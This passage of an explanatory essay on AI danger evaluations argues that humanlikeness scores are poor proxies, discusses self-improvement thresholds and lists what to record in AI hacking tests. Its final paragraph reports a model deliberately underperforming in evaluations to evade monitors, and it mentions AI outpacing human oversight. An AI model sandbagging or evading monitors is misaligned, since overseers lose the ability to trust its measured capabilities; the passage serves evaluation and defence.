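But a likeness score was a loose proxy even in 2025, when GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, and it has since become almost useless. Between early 2025 and December 2026, the best models went from failing every expert-level puzzle to solving Zero Energy in every completed run. A model that already matched people in early 2025 could not have gained anything on a likeness score over that period, so the proxy stopped working before the dangerous improvements came.

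Researchers don't need a proxy when they can test the ability directly, as AISI has done with hacking since 2023. The judges' freedom to ask new questions is still worth keeping. A hacking examiner can keep it by changing the target network between attempts, without judging whether the attacker seems human.

### AI that does AI research

Human level could be a turning point because AI systems as good as people at AI research could help to build better systems, which could then do better research. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the superpower that Bostrom calls intelligence amplification. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's view that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. On this argument, a monitor should watch for the moment AI reaches human level.

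This is a strong point about research ability, but it doesn't support measuring how humanlike a system is. A system could design better training methods and still be bad at small talk, or it could converse charmingly without ever having a useful idea.

Human-level research skill may not be the turning point either. If AI does 80% of the work of a research project in almost no time, and people do the remaining 20% at their usual speed, the project takes a fifth as long. Research then moves five times as fast, even though the AI can't do any researcher's whole job. On the other hand, a thousand copies of an AI as skilled as a competent researcher make up something like a large laboratory, but they may produce fewer new ideas than a thousand different people because they think alike.

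OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be met through either skill or speed. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the two alternatives as a superhuman research scientist, or AI that produces a generation's worth of model improvement much faster than before. It puts the required speed-up at five times, compared with two for Anthropic, though speed-ups could exceed both. A year's progress would take about ten weeks at five times the usual pace and six months at twice the pace.

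The post criticizes OpenAI's threshold because OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement precisely enough to measure, and because self-improvement was the only tracked area in its GPT-5.5 report that no outside evaluator had tested. It proposes that OpenAI should stop development when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. That limit would be easier to check, but METR's tasks mostly test software work, and a long horizon on those doesn't prove that a system can choose a good research direction.

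### What to record instead

Anyone monitoring danger should record the effects a system can cause and the conditions under which it causes them. The table gives some examples from 2026.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Success at a goal set in advance | GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in 12 of 12 runs |
| The defences it faced | Automatic protection, but no human defenders |
| Its starting position and any human help | Inside the network without credentials, and no help |
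| Time and cost per success | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |
| How many copies took part and whether they communicated | About 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack |
| How soon others will have the same ability | Freely downloadable models lag by 4 to 6 months |
| Harm outside tests | Reports of AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC |

The delay before others catch up matters because a developer can restrict access to its own model but not to one that anyone can download. In its 2025 tests, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months. Based on the newer figure, the NCSC expects downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, which gives defenders a rough deadline for protecting their networks.

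Counts of real attacks are useful because they don't depend on how realistic a test is. According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But such counts also rise when victims become more alert to AI, and attackers don't say which tools they used.

Some important measurements are still missing. AISI did not test how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, which would require comparing people who had the model with people who did not. A similar experiment could measure what coordination adds by comparing agents that attack a network separately with an equal number that share messages.

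Tests of effects share a weakness with the imitation game, since a system can perform below its ability in both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had told the model to do this, so the result shows ability, not inclination. Evaluators can check a low score on a cyber range by briefly training a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the copy's performance jumps after a few examples, the model probably already had most of the skill.
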